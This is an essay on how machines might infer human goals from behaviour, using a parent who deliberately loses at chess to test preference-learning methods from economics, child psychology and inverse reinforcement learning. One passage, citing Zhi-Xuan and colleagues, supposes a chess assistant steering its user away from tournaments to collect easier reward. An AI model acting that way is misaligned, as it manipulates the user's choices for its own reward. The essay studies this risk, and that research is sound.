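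How children play does not reliably show what they understand. Schmidt and colleagues also let the children take turns, after a warm-up meant to make them less reluctant to take another player's disks. Before Max's turns, three-year-olds took 32 per cent of their disks from his tower and five-year-olds took 44 per cent. Afterwards the figures were 48 and 56 per cent. None of these figures differed reliably from an even split, and the two age groups did not differ reliably from each other.

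Attitude accounted for some of the variation among the older children. Before the game, the researchers noted which children made competitive remarks, such as "I will win the stickers!" The five-year-olds who made such remarks later took 65 per cent of their disks from Max, compared with 38 per cent for the others. Among three-year-olds the two figures were nearly the same. So a five-year-old who takes disks from the neutral tower may understand the game well but not care much about beating a puppet.

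### Choosing a harder game

Older children change the game itself to suit their purpose in playing. *Fun isn't easy* reports two preregistered experiments with 124 children aged 5 to 10. The children learned a new game and chose how to set it up, either to play for fun or to play to win. When playing to win, they made the game easier if they had the chance, but they chose differently when playing for fun.

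An observer who assumed that everybody plays to win would misread the children who were playing for fun. Suppose a child can throw a ball from a near line, where she wins nine times in ten, or from a far line, where she wins five times in ten, and she chooses the far line. The observer would think she had made a mistake, perhaps because she overrates her aim, but the far line is a good choice if she wants an exciting game.

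With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the near line is worth 0.8 and the far line 0. Under the Boltzmann formula, a fairly reliable player who wants to win (β = 5) would choose the far line less than 2 per cent of the time. If half the children who were playing for fun chose it, an observer who assumed they wanted to win could fit their choices only by setting β to 0, which means that they choose at random. The observer would then expect children to choose at random even when they play to win. The experiments suggest otherwise, because children who are trying to win evidently know which settings help them.

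These children were not losing on purpose. A child who chooses a harder game may still try as hard as anyone to win it, as Nguyen's striving players do. We can infer something about her purpose in playing from the settings she chooses, and about her in-game goal from how she then plays.

### When a child always succeeds

A parent who loses on purpose usually hopes that the child won't notice. A 2016 experiment by Palmquist, Jaswal and Rutherford bears on how likely this is. *Failure is an essential part of learning*, a BOLD article from their research group at Amherst College, describes the experiment. Four- and five-year-olds played a searching game with two adults on a computer screen. The adults took turns hiding an object in one of two places. One always gave the child a clue about where it was, and the other never did.

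Half the children played an unrigged game, so they found more objects with the helpful adult than with the unhelpful one. The researchers rigged the game for the other half so that they found the object wherever they looked. Later, the researchers asked all the children which adult they wanted to help them in future games.

The children who had sometimes failed preferred the helpful adult and could identify her, while those who had always succeeded showed no preference and could not say which adult was more helpful. Even a single failure made children much more sensitive to how the adults had behaved.

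In the rigged game, the children succeeded every time with both adults, so success could not help them tell the adults apart. But one adult gave visible clues on every turn and the other never did. This was all the evidence the children needed, and they did not use it. The researchers believe that constant success gave the children a sense of control, so they had no reason to care who was helping. Children under eight often treat games of luck as if skill could affect them, and these children may have believed that they were good at finding things.

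A child who wins every game of chess against a parent may be in a similar position. She has little reason to wonder why the parent left a piece undefended, and an obvious explanation for her wins is that she plays well. If the result carries over to chess, the games Armstrong won by accident would have made his daughter pay more attention to how he was playing.

The comparison is limited because neither adult was playing against the child, and the researchers asked who had been helpful, not whether somebody had tried to lose. Finding a hidden object also takes no skill, whereas a child who captures a queen in chess has at least noticed that the capture was possible. The experiment is better evidence of when children start to look for intentions than of how well they read them.

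### The same outcome for different reasons

Children begin to tell deliberate failures from accidental ones well before they can play games with rules. In *Unwilling versus unable* (2005), Behne, Carpenter and colleagues had a woman hand toys to infants of 6, 9, 12 and 18 months. Sometimes the infant did not get the toy, either because the woman was unwilling to give it (she teased the infant with it or played with it herself) or because she was unable to (for example, she dropped it).

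Infants aged nine months and older were more impatient when a woman was unwilling to give them a toy than when she was unable to. They reached for the toy or looked away more when she was unwilling. Six-month-olds showed no sign of making this distinction. The infants went without the toy in both cases, so the older ones must have been responding to something other than the result.

An infant who reacts differently to a woman who teases and a woman who drops a toy may not be responding to the woman's intention. The two women move differently, and the infant might dislike the teasing without understanding what the woman wants. The evidence that infants understand intentions is stronger for somewhat older infants, of about 15 to 18 months, who respond to other people's failed attempts in several kinds of experiment.

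The accidents were presumably staged too, because the experimenter had to drop the toy at the right moment, but the infants treated them as real. A parent who pretends to overlook a checkmate similarly relies on the child to believe the mistake is real.

Another experiment kept the action the same and changed only the circumstances. In a 2002 study by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. For some infants, her hands were busy holding a blanket around her, and for others they lay free on the table. The infants copied the odd method more often when her hands had been free. The researchers called this *rational imitation*. An adult who used her head when her hands were free must have had some reason to, whereas one with busy hands had no better way to press the lamp.

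Reasoning about weak moves is similar. When a strong player makes a bad move, observers have reason to ask what it was for if a good move was easily available, but not if there were no good moves. If 14-month-olds reason this way, they can make the basic inference long before they learn chess.

Later researchers have offered simpler explanations. Markus Paulus and colleagues argued in 2011 that infants find it easier to copy an action that matches what their own bodies can do. An infant who leans forward to touch a lamp with her head needs to support herself with her hands on the table, and the adult's hands were also on the table when they were free. Miriam Beisert and colleagues argued in 2012 that the blanket distracted the infants from the action. Either explanation could account for the original result even if the infants did not think about the adult's reasons. The experiment is therefore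 stronger evidence that infants are sensitive to circumstances than that they have a theory of why people act.

### Whether agreement makes the readings right

By adulthood, people largely agree on what others are trying to do. In *Humans interpreting humans* (2019), Armstrong gives some deliberately obvious examples. Somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you. Drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Somebody close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. Most people, including those described, would accept these statements, even though nobody has scanned the angry person's brain and behaviour alone cannot establish what that person wants.

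Armstrong's explanation is that natural selection reused the same mental machinery instead of producing separate machinery for each task. Humans assess one another with the same machinery, and each person tends to assess others with the machinery they use on themselves. As a result, people's models of themselves, of one another and of third parties largely agree. He accepts that the agreement is imperfect and varies between cultures, between individuals and within one individual.

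Armstrong then proposes a normative assumption that if two people are both human, each one's model of the other's preferences and rationality is informative about what those are. A machine using this assumption could draw on the judgements of people who watched him play his daughter, most of whom would probably say he was trying to be kind. Nobody would first have to write a formal theory of kindness or of chess blunders. The assumption also rules out perverse planners in practice, because people hardly ever use one to explain an ordinary person's behaviour.

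The wording is modest, since a model can be informative without being correct. How informative it is depends partly on whether people make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each of five observers is right about such games four times in five, and all five tell an undecided listener that a player lost on purpose. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that they are right are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If they share the same machinery so completely that they would all be wrong together, the odds are only 4 to 1, the same as for one observer. Armstrong's explanation of why people agree is therefore also a reason to give their agreement less weight.

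People can agree on a judgement and all be wrong. Children under eight, for example, often agree that skill matters in games of pure luck. Adults may also share errors, which would be harder to detect because there is nobody older and wiser to point them out. A reader of Armstrong's post raised a similar doubt, suggesting that what people take to be their goals may only be signals they send to one another. A parent who loses on purpose might sincerely say that it is for the child's confidence, and the neighbours might agree, although the parent mostly wants to avoid tears at bedtime. If everyone is inclined towards the flattering explanation, the parent's own account will not correct the neighbours' judgement.

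People can check some of these judgements against later evidence. Kasparov's long silence at lunch supported the view that he had missed the draw, and the phone messages in sumo confirmed suspicions that spectators could not have settled by watching. Such checks work well for choosing between ordinary explanations, but they cannot establish the shared assumptions behind those explanations, because people use the same assumptions to interpret a silence or a confession.

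Agreement does more to settle what people mean by a mistake than what happened in a particular game. If nearly everybody says that a player who wants to win and overlooks a checkmate has made a mistake, they partly determine what the word means, as shared usage does for any word. A machine meant to use the word as people do could reasonably take this normative assumption from them. But everyone watching a game could agree that Kasparov overlooked something and be wrong, because whether he did is a fact about him.

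Modellers of human choice already rely on this agreement, often without saying so. Armstrong points out that they choose scenarios and adjust their formulas until the simulated agent seems human. He accepts this if they admit that they are projecting their own view of human rationality onto the agent. Alanqary and colleagues were open about it, since they scored their model by how closely it matched human judgements. A high score is evidence about the agent's goals only to the extent that people read behaviour correctly.

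The assumption also gives no way to decide whose model to trust when people disagree. When Armstrong managed to lose to his daughter on purpose, she presumably believed that he had tried to win and that she had beaten him. Another adult at the table would have said that he let her win. Both models count as informative because both people are human, and the daughter had watched his moves most closely. But he had chosen those moves to mislead her, and a machine that gave her opinion equal weight would need to be given a reason to trust it less.

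## Whether the preference itself depends on context

Suppose a machine correctly infers that a parent tries to lose at chess against a small daughter but tries to win in a prize match. It still has to choose between two explanations. The parent may have different preferences in the two games, or may want the same things everywhere but need to lose one game and win the other to get them.

### One set of wants in two places

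Some invented numbers show how a single preference could produce both behaviours. In this example, the parent's utility, a number for how good an outcome is by the parent's own standards, is the sum of money in thousands of dollars, 5 for winning, and 20 if the daughter comes away encouraged. The probability that she does is 0.7 if she wins and 0.3 if she loses. The match pays the same as Kasparov's did, and no child is involved.

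| | Parent wins | Parent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Game at home | 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 |
| Prize match | 700 + 5 = 705 | 400 |

Under the same utility function, the parent does better by losing at home and far better by winning the match. The parent's in-game goal changes, but the value they place on money, victory and encouraging the child does not.

The rival account gives the parent two utility functions, one that favours losing at home and one that favours winning in matches. It fits these games as well as the single function does, but the two accounts differ over new games. If a grandparent offers the parent $5,000 for beating the girl, the single function gives 16 for winning and 14 for losing, so the parent should now try to win. Any prize above $3,000 would be enough. If instead the girl grows older, and a win encourages her with probability 0.6 and a defeat with probability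 0.5, losing is worth 12 to the parent and winning 15. The parent then stops losing to her, although the parent's goals haven't changed. The two-function account makes no prediction in either case until someone decides which function applies.

Whether a preference changes with context depends partly on how an observer describes it. A utility function u(x, c) that changes with the context c is also a fixed function of the result x and the context together, so an observer can always combine two preferences into one by counting the context as part of the outcome. Describing the preference as stable is useful only if a few quantities, such as money and encouragement, explain behaviour in many contexts.

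A stable preference function does not comfortably fit the parent who sits down to lose but becomes absorbed in winning. The daughter, the stakes and her chances of being encouraged are the same at move fifteen as at move one, so the function still gives 14 for losing and 11 for winning. If we keep that function, we have to call the win a mistake. It seems at least as natural to say that the parent wanted something else for ten minutes.

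### The guest who avoids the largest slice

An economist might hope to avoid the question by checking only whether the parent's choices are consistent with one another. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts two ways of judging choices. Older models of utility start from a preference with some content, such as a desire for pleasure, and judge choices by whether they serve it. Revealed preference theory starts from the choices themselves and defines consistency without mentioning motives.

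One common test of consistency is whether a person who picks an option from a menu would still pick it if other options were removed. According to *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002), choices pass this test exactly when a single ranking of the options explains them all.

The economist Amartya Sen questioned the revealed-preference approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), and he later described a tea-party guest whose choices fail its test of consistency. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake, the guest takes the medium one. If someone else has already taken the large slice, he takes the small one. He has therefore chosen medium over small on one occasion and small over medium on another. Both times, his aim was to have as much cake as he could without taking the largest slice.

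In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

A kind parent may choose chess moves much as the guest chooses cake. Suppose the parent usually considers three moves and plays the second strongest. In a similar position where the strongest move is missing, the parent plays the weaker of the remaining two. An observer who knows nothing about the daughter will think the parent has reversed a preference between those two moves for no reason, while someone who knows about her will see that the parent is holding back by a steady amount.

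Choices can also pass the test when something is badly wrong. A guest who wants a large slice but always takes the smallest is consistent, and so is the perverse chess player. Kalai and colleagues say that an observer who knew the context would doubt a ranking that fitted every choice but clearly minimised the person's well-being. Without the context, the observer would probably find the ranking persuasive.

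Some of Sen's critics reply that he has described the options badly. If a medium slice beside a larger one is a different option from a medium slice that is the largest on the plate, the guest has a single ranking and his choices are consistent. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) offer a formal alternative that defines rationality relative to the norms in force. The guest's norm would rule out the largest slice, and he would choose the biggest of the rest. Both repairs save the formal theory, but anyone making them must already know about greed or good manners, as Sen claimed.

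### Conditions that should not matter

Sen's guest responds to something he cares about, but people also respond to things they don't care about, such as the order in which a form lists the options. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel use the term *ancillary condition* for a feature of the situation that may change what a person chooses but has no bearing on which option is better for them. They rank one option above another only if the person never picks the second when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

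Suppose an app asks a parent every evening to choose a gentle game, a serious game or no game. The parent always picks whichever game is listed first and never picks "no game". If the order is an ancillary condition, the method ranks both games above no game but neither above the other. Someone who wanted to help could suggest playing but would have no grounds for recommending one game over the other. The method leaves the ranking incomplete where the person's choices conflict, to avoid attributing a preference that those choices don't support.

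If every choice counts, one mistaken choice can stop an analyst from ranking one option above another. Kasparov presumably always preferred a draw to a loss, but he resigned a drawn position against Deep Blue, and counting that choice would remove the ranking. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst set aside a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Kasparov's reaction when he learned that the position was drawn is such evidence.

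The analyst also has to decide which conditions are ancillary, meaning that they affect choices but have no bearing on welfare. If the daughter's presence were ancillary, the parent would sometimes choose to win and sometimes to lose, and neither result would rank above the other. If her encouragement is part of the outcome, the same choices are consistent and informative. Most people would treat the daughter as relevant to welfare and the order of the list as ancillary, but they have to rely on their understanding of parents and lists, because the parent's choices vary with both.

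### When any behaviour is consistent

An observer can make any behaviour consistent by describing outcomes finely enough. The philosopher John Broome illustrates the danger in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, which violates standard decision theory.

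Maurice's preferences are no longer circular if staying at home after refusing Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing the mountains. There are then four outcomes, which he ranks from best to worst: staying home instead of visiting Rome, visiting Rome, going to the mountains, and staying home instead of going to the mountains.

This seems fair to Maurice, but the same method would excuse anybody. A parent might try to lose to a daughter on Tuesdays and beat her on Wednesdays, though the daughter's mood is the same and the parent can give no reason. An observer could remove the inconsistency by saying that the parent likes losing on Tuesdays and winning on Wednesdays. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović criticises this way of rescuing the requirements of rationality and cites Broome's warning that it can leave those requirements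 empty.

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. Cowardice might justify a preference, so Maurice may be rational. The presence of a child who needs encouragement justifies one too, but the day of the week by itself does not.

Broome's rule is a normative assumption, because no record of the parent's games could show which differences justify a preference. People may also disagree about how to apply it. For example, a player might want to lose to an old rival on the anniversary of a friend's death. Most people who knew the story would accept that reason, but an observer who knew only the date would think it arbitrary. If a machine's builders left a strange but sincere preference off the list of justified ones, the machine would treat it as an error.

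Broome uses his argument against *moderate Humeanism*, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the view, partly by arguing that standard decision theory already assumes the description of a problem captures everything relevant. If so, a decision theorist need not worry about endless redescription. But the builder of a learning machine has to write the description, and so has to decide what is relevant.

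#### Counting rankings instead

Kalai and colleagues suggest a limit on redescription that requires no view about what counts as a good reason. They allow a person several rankings, each used for some menus, and look for the smallest number of rankings that explains every choice. An observer can explain any single choice in retrospect with a ranking that puts the chosen option first, and with N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain all the choices. As N grows, almost every possible pattern of choices needs that many. Their proof implies that with 20 options, fewer than one pattern in 500 can be explained with fewer than 19 rankings. So if two rankings explain everything a parent does, the observer has found a real regularity.

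Some people who seem sensible do need two rankings to explain their choices. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who acts as morally as possible until this would require too great a sacrifice, and then does whatever is best for themselves. Suppose a parent can spend Saturday playing a gentle game with their daughter or giving a paid chess exhibition, and chooses the game. A chess camp then becomes available, which would be best of all for her, but the parent cannot afford it. Under this rule, the parent stops trying to act morally and chooses the exhibition. No single ranking of the three options fits both choices, so the preference seems to change with the options available.

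Counting rankings works poorly for Sen's guest, however. With three slices he needs two rankings, for example one with the medium slice first and one with the small slice first, and neither has anything to do with looking greedy. The number of rankings also rises with the number of slices, reaching ten for a thousand slices, though his aim is no more complicated. Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude and agree with Sen that if a description leaves out motives, values or conventions, it is better to correct the description.

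### What a learner has to keep fixed

These arguments matter for inverse reinforcement learning because one of its most promising methods is to watch the same person in many environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a learner that chooses the environments. After each one, the learner keeps only the reward functions that would make the observed behaviour optimal in every environment so far.

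In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about a square y on the way. By moving the walls, the learner discovers that the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. The agent therefore values y, and the learner can use the distances to estimate how much it values y compared with x.

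Amin and Singh prove that a learner that can arrange any environment needs only a few experiments. The learner first pairs up the candidates for the best state and has the agent choose one from each pair, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. It finds the worst state in the same way. Then, for each remaining state, it offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For a thousand states and an accuracy of one part in a thousand, this takes about 30 experiments.

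This method would easily recover the chess-playing parent's preferences about victory and encouragement. Leaving money aside, the best outcome is to win and see the daughter encouraged (25), and the worst is to lose and see her discouraged (0). Losing to an encouraged daughter is worth 20, so the parent would be indifferent between that and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. Winning against a discouraged daughter is worth 5, so the equivalent gamble has a 20 per cent chance of the best outcome and an 80 per cent chance of the worst. The learner would learn the parent's values, but in different units.

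No experimenter could arrange all this for a real family, and Amin and Singh call such unlimited power unrealistic. So they also tested a learner that could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. When a method saw only one maze, its largest error about the value of any square averaged more than 5, even for the best method. A learner that chose further mazes could narrow down what each square might be worth to the agent.

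The method assumes that the agent acts optimally and that its reward function stays the same across environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a reason not to rely on the first assumption, and the chess cases cast doubt on the second.

#### Leaving the child out

Suppose the learner records only whether the parent wins or loses. At home the parent chooses to lose, so losing must be worth at least as much as winning. In the match the parent chooses to win, so winning must be worth at least as much as losing. A fixed reward function can satisfy both conditions only if the two results are worth the same, so the learner has to conclude that the parent doesn't care who wins. That reward function fits any behaviour and therefore predicts nothing. A learner with a Boltzmann model that saw equally many games of each kind would reach much the same result by treating the parent's choices as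 random.

A partly improved description can be more dangerous because it may remove the contradiction without removing the error. Suppose the learner also records money, and its reward function gives the parent w for each thousand dollars and v for winning. The game at home implies that v is zero or less. The match implies that 300w + v is zero or more. If w is 1, any value of v from −300 to 0 satisfies both conditions. The learner can therefore conclude that the parent dislikes winning and has to be paid to do it. It will then expect the parent to lose on purpose to a friend at the chess club, when the true function favours winning by 5 to 0.

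A game at the club would correct part of this. If the parent tries to beat the friend with no money at stake, v must be zero or more, which leaves only zero. The learner then infers that the parent is indifferent to winning except for money, and it still can't explain why the parent keeps losing to the daughter. More games won't help until somebody adds the daughter's encouragement, or something closely connected with it, to the description.

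#### Letting the reward vary

The builder could instead give the learner a separate reward function for each context. This removes every contradiction, but nothing learned in one context carries over to another. If ten yes-or-no facts describe a context, such as whether a child is playing and whether there is a prize, there are 1,024 contexts, and observing two of them gives the learner no information about the other 1,022. When the parent plays the daughter's best friend at a school fair, the learner has no basis for predicting kindness. The function with three fixed parts would at least raise the question of whether the parent wants to encourage the friend too.

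*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a later paper on learning from several tasks, aims mainly to generalise to new tasks. It contrasts this with earlier work that tried to reproduce good behaviour in environments the learner had already seen. A learner can generalise to new tasks only if something about the person stays the same across tasks.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, suggests an intermediate method, which is to learn a separate model for each value and combine the models with weights that depend on the context. A learner could work out once what encourages children, and give this more weight in a living room than in a tournament hall. The weights could still vary too freely, but this method has far fewer numbers to learn than a separate reward function for every context would.

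According to the same paper, a capable machine whose reward depends on context has an incentive to seek out contexts where reward is easy to get, if it adds up its reward across contexts. A chess assistant might get more reward for helping its user lose to a child than for helping the user beat a grandmaster, and it would then gain by steering the user away from tournaments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building machines that have no preference between outcomes in different contexts, though they say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

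The builder of a learner can therefore remove a contradiction between choices in at least three ways: by adding a feature to the outcomes, by letting the reward change with the context, or by treating one of the choices as a mistake. Adding the child as a feature is clearly right for the parent. Treating the choice as a mistake is right for Kasparov's resignation, and letting the reward change may be right for the parent who became absorbed in an attack. But in each case, all three repairs could fit the recorded behaviour.

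### Whether preferences are the right thing to learn

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much of this trouble comes from treating preferences as the basic unit. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons, and they argue that without the reasons nobody can reliably predict which new options a person would endorse.

Two parents could both assign a utility of 14 to losing and 11 to winning against their children at home. One wants the child to become confident and the other wants a quiet bedtime, but they lose the same games in the same way. If a chess teacher then tells them that a hard-fought defeat would upset their children tonight but help them by next month, the parents should respond differently from each other. An observer who knew only their preferences about tonight's result would have no reason to expect this difference.

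Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several distinct values, weighs those values against each other where possible, and then acts. Before losing on purpose, a parent might ask whether it would encourage the child, whether it would be honest, and whether the game would be fun. The parent may willingly give up a little fun for encouragement but have no settled view on how much honesty to give up. They call this a *preferential gap*, in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good. A single utility function cannot represent such a gap because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

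They also stress that people's goals and obligations differ between roles, such as parent and worker, and that some preferences depend on other people, such as a parent's concern for a child's well-being. Modellers can capture part of this by giving weight to the child's utility in the parent's utility function. The 20 points for encouragement are a crude version of that.

But critics object to what those 20 points imply. Because the function counts money in thousands of dollars, it values the child's encouragement at $20,000 in every context. Few parents have ever decided on such a figure, and some would refuse to name one. The function assumes there is already an answer to discover, even though the parent has never compared the money with the encouragement.

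A defender of preferences can reply that a summary can be useful without being the foundation of anything. People may well construct their preferences from values and reasons, but a utility function can still record the result compactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant much of this. They say reward functions are useful in practice partly because they are compact. They also accept that a single reward function can be appropriate in narrow settings without serious dilemmas, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people usually know how to trade one value against another there.

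The defender can add that reasons are even harder to infer from behaviour than preferences are. Many combinations of values and weights lead to the same ranking, just as a parent who wants a confident child and a parent who wants a quiet bedtime both lose the game on purpose. A learner that has to infer values instead of preferences must therefore find out more from the same evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone might not carry enough information about people's values, and they look partly to language for the rest.

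Their criticism is therefore more convincing about what a machine should represent than about how it could learn this from behaviour. It also matters more when the machine faces situations less like those it has observed. Valuing a child's encouragement at $20,000 does little harm in deciding whether to lose at chess, since nobody is likely to offer that trade during a game. If a machine used the same figure to help choose the child's school, it would be relying on a comparison that the parent had never made.

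## What preference-learning methods make of a deliberate loss

A machine has to learn people's preferences or values from what they do, which requires a *human model*, a set of assumptions about how people turn goals into actions. A parent who loses at chess on purpose is a useful test of such models because the parent plays badly most of the time without being careless or confused.

### Noise that may not point the wrong way

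Boltzmann rationality remains a common human model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent often has to choose between a strong move, which wins 90 per cent of games, and a weak one, which wins 60 per cent. The parent plays the weak move four times in five. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, each move is worth its chance of winning. The odds of the weak move against the strong one are then exp(β × (0.6 − 0.9)), and they have to equal 4. This gives

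β = ln 4 ÷ (0.6 − 0.9) ≈ −4.6

If a loss is worth 1 and a win 0, the moves are worth 0.4 and 0.1, and the fitted β is +4.6. The two fits give every series of moves the same probability, because swapping the values of a win and a loss reverses the sign of both β and the difference in value between the moves.

Researchers usually exclude negative values of β. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, require it to be above zero. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, let their version run from zero, where choices are random, to infinity. If β can't be negative, a learner that assumes the parent wants to win can do no better than β = 0.

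| Goal the learner assumes | Values of β allowed | Best fit | Chance of the weak move under that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | Any | −4.6 | 80% |
| To lose | Any | 4.6 | 80% |
| To win | Zero or more | 0 | 50% |

Under the fit in the last row, the parent wants to win but moves at random. A chess assistant that relied on this fit would take over whenever it could, since such a player needs as much help as possible.

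A learner that considers both winning and losing as possible goals does much better. After ten moves, eight of them weak, the hypothesis that the parent wants to lose fits the moves about 7 times as well as random play does. After 100 moves in the same proportion, it fits more than 200 million times as well. So once the learner considers losing as a goal, the ban on negative β helps it infer the parent's goal correctly. However, the same ban misleads it about a player who wants to win but falls into the same trap four times in five.

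Armstrong's games are harder to fit, because he wanted his daughter to earn her win. In the earlier example, a parent can play the strongest move, leave a trick open or give away the queen, which gives the parent a 95, 60 or 10 per cent chance of winning, respectively. Suppose the parent leaves the trick open 80 per cent of the time and plays each of the other moves 10 per cent of the time.

In a Boltzmann model, probability rises or falls steadily with the value of the move, so the middle move can never be the most likely. Its probability is at most about 34 per cent, whatever the value of β. The best fit, β ≈ 0.3, gives the three moves probabilities of 37, 34 and 29 per cent from best to worst, which would mean the parent plays almost at random with a slight preference for winning. Adding "wants to lose" to the list of possible goals doesn't help, because it only reverses the order of the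 moves and leaves the same one in the middle.

Suppose the learner instead values each move by the chance that the daughter earns a win, which is 5, 40 and 0 per cent. With β at about 5.5, the parent has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the trick, so the parent who looked almost random turns out to be quite reliable.

### Mistakes with causes

Boltzmann rationality treats every error as noise. Evans and colleagues wanted a model in which errors have causes, and they chose false beliefs and temptation. They give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict that person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person values.

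Their imaginary agent walks through a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. It divides the value of anything d steps in the future by 1 + kd, where k measures its impatience. People who discount in this way take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A *naive* agent does not foresee this change of mind, so it takes the shortest route to the Vegetarian Cafe, passes the Donut Store and gives in. A *sophisticated* agent foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the store. From an agent's path, the program infers the likely combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise.

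In one test, the agent ate doughnuts on two outings and reached the cafe on a third, by the long route. The program estimated a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of the 50 people who saw the same outings thought it did. Both figures are close to even, so the match is weak evidence for the model. More usefully, the program could infer that someone prefers the option they chose less often, while a model with noise alone did not make that inference.

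People's explanations also depended on what they knew about the agent. In one experiment, 120 people were told that the agent had accurate knowledge, and saw it go to the cafe twice beforehand. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Two smaller groups saw almost the same paths without either piece of information, and rated explanations involving false beliefs or plain preferences above temptation.

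The hypotheses do not include wanting to lose, because the agent's goals are restaurants. But the method could include it if someone replaced the restaurants with the results of a game, and it would then explain two of the awkward cases. Armstrong's false belief about what his daughter could see accounts for the games he won by accident. Temptation could account for the parent who sits down to lose and gets carried away by an attack.

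Suppose the attack is worth 6 to the parent when it begins, the daughter's confidence is worth 10 when it comes five moves later, and k is 1. Ten moves before the attack, the parent values the attack at 6 ÷ 11, or about 0.55, and the daughter's confidence at 10 ÷ 16, or about 0.63, and so plans to lose. When the chance to attack arrives, the attack is worth 6 and her confidence only 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, so the parent attacks, although the parent's values have not changed. A sophisticated parent would have foreseen this and steered for a dull position from the start.

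Each kind of mistake added to the model also gives the learner another way to explain a lost game as a failed attempt to win. For example, a parent who wants to win may wrongly believe that a weak move is strong, or may be unable to resist a flashy one. The learner therefore gets better at attributing Kasparov's loss to error, but needs more evidence to conclude that Armstrong lost on purpose.

Alanqary and colleagues write that earlier models could not explain losing a game of chess, by which they mean losing through honest mistakes. Their second experiment tested mistaken goals. An agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words and sometimes misspelled it, for example as "paer" instead of "pear". People recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were in the stack. The Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which was fewer moves away. The new model's estimates correlated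 with people's judgements at 0.86.

The model does this by letting the agent's goal change. At every step there is a small chance that the goal turns into a scrambled version of the original, and once it has, the same chance that it changes back. The parent who drifts from trying to lose to trying to win and back again moves between goals in much the same way. But the model treats any change of goal as a confusion between similar things, such as "paer" and "pear", and winning at chess is not similar to losing in that way.

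#### Options the player never saw

A blunder often differs from a deliberate loss in that the player didn't notice the better move. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

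Kasparov's resignation against Deep Blue has the same form. If his only options were to resign or to play on and lose, resigning reveals almost nothing about which result he wanted. But if the learner counts the draw by perpetual check that he missed as one of his options, his resignation becomes evidence that he preferred no points to half a point. In the reverse error, the learner assumes that a parent overlooked a checkmate the parent actually saw, and so learns nothing from the parent's decision not to play it.

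Freedman and colleagues simulated several versions of the error in small grid worlds, and the median loss of reward was zero for every version. They also proved that the harm and the benefit cancel on average when the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the learner is equally likely to err in either direction. In the worst version, the best option was missing from the person's set but present in the learner's, as when a chess player overlooks a checkmate, and each set also contained options the other lacked. Its losses could be ten times as large as those of the milder versions, and in the extreme case the learner inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

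### Learning the mistakes from data

A programmer who cannot list every human error might hope to learn the planner from examples instead. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this with a neural network that takes a maze and a reward function and produces a policy. They had to add assumptions because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both the planner and the reward from behaviour alone.

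They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and they tried two further assumptions separately. The first was that the learner is given the person's goals in some of the tasks, so it can learn how the person plans in those tasks and apply that to the rest. The second was that the person is close to optimal, so the network can start by imitating a perfect planner and adjust from there.

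They tested the idea on 12 simulated agents, including impatient, short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones. The table shows the reward a machine earned by acting on what it had inferred, as a share of the maximum possible.

| Source of the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
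| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

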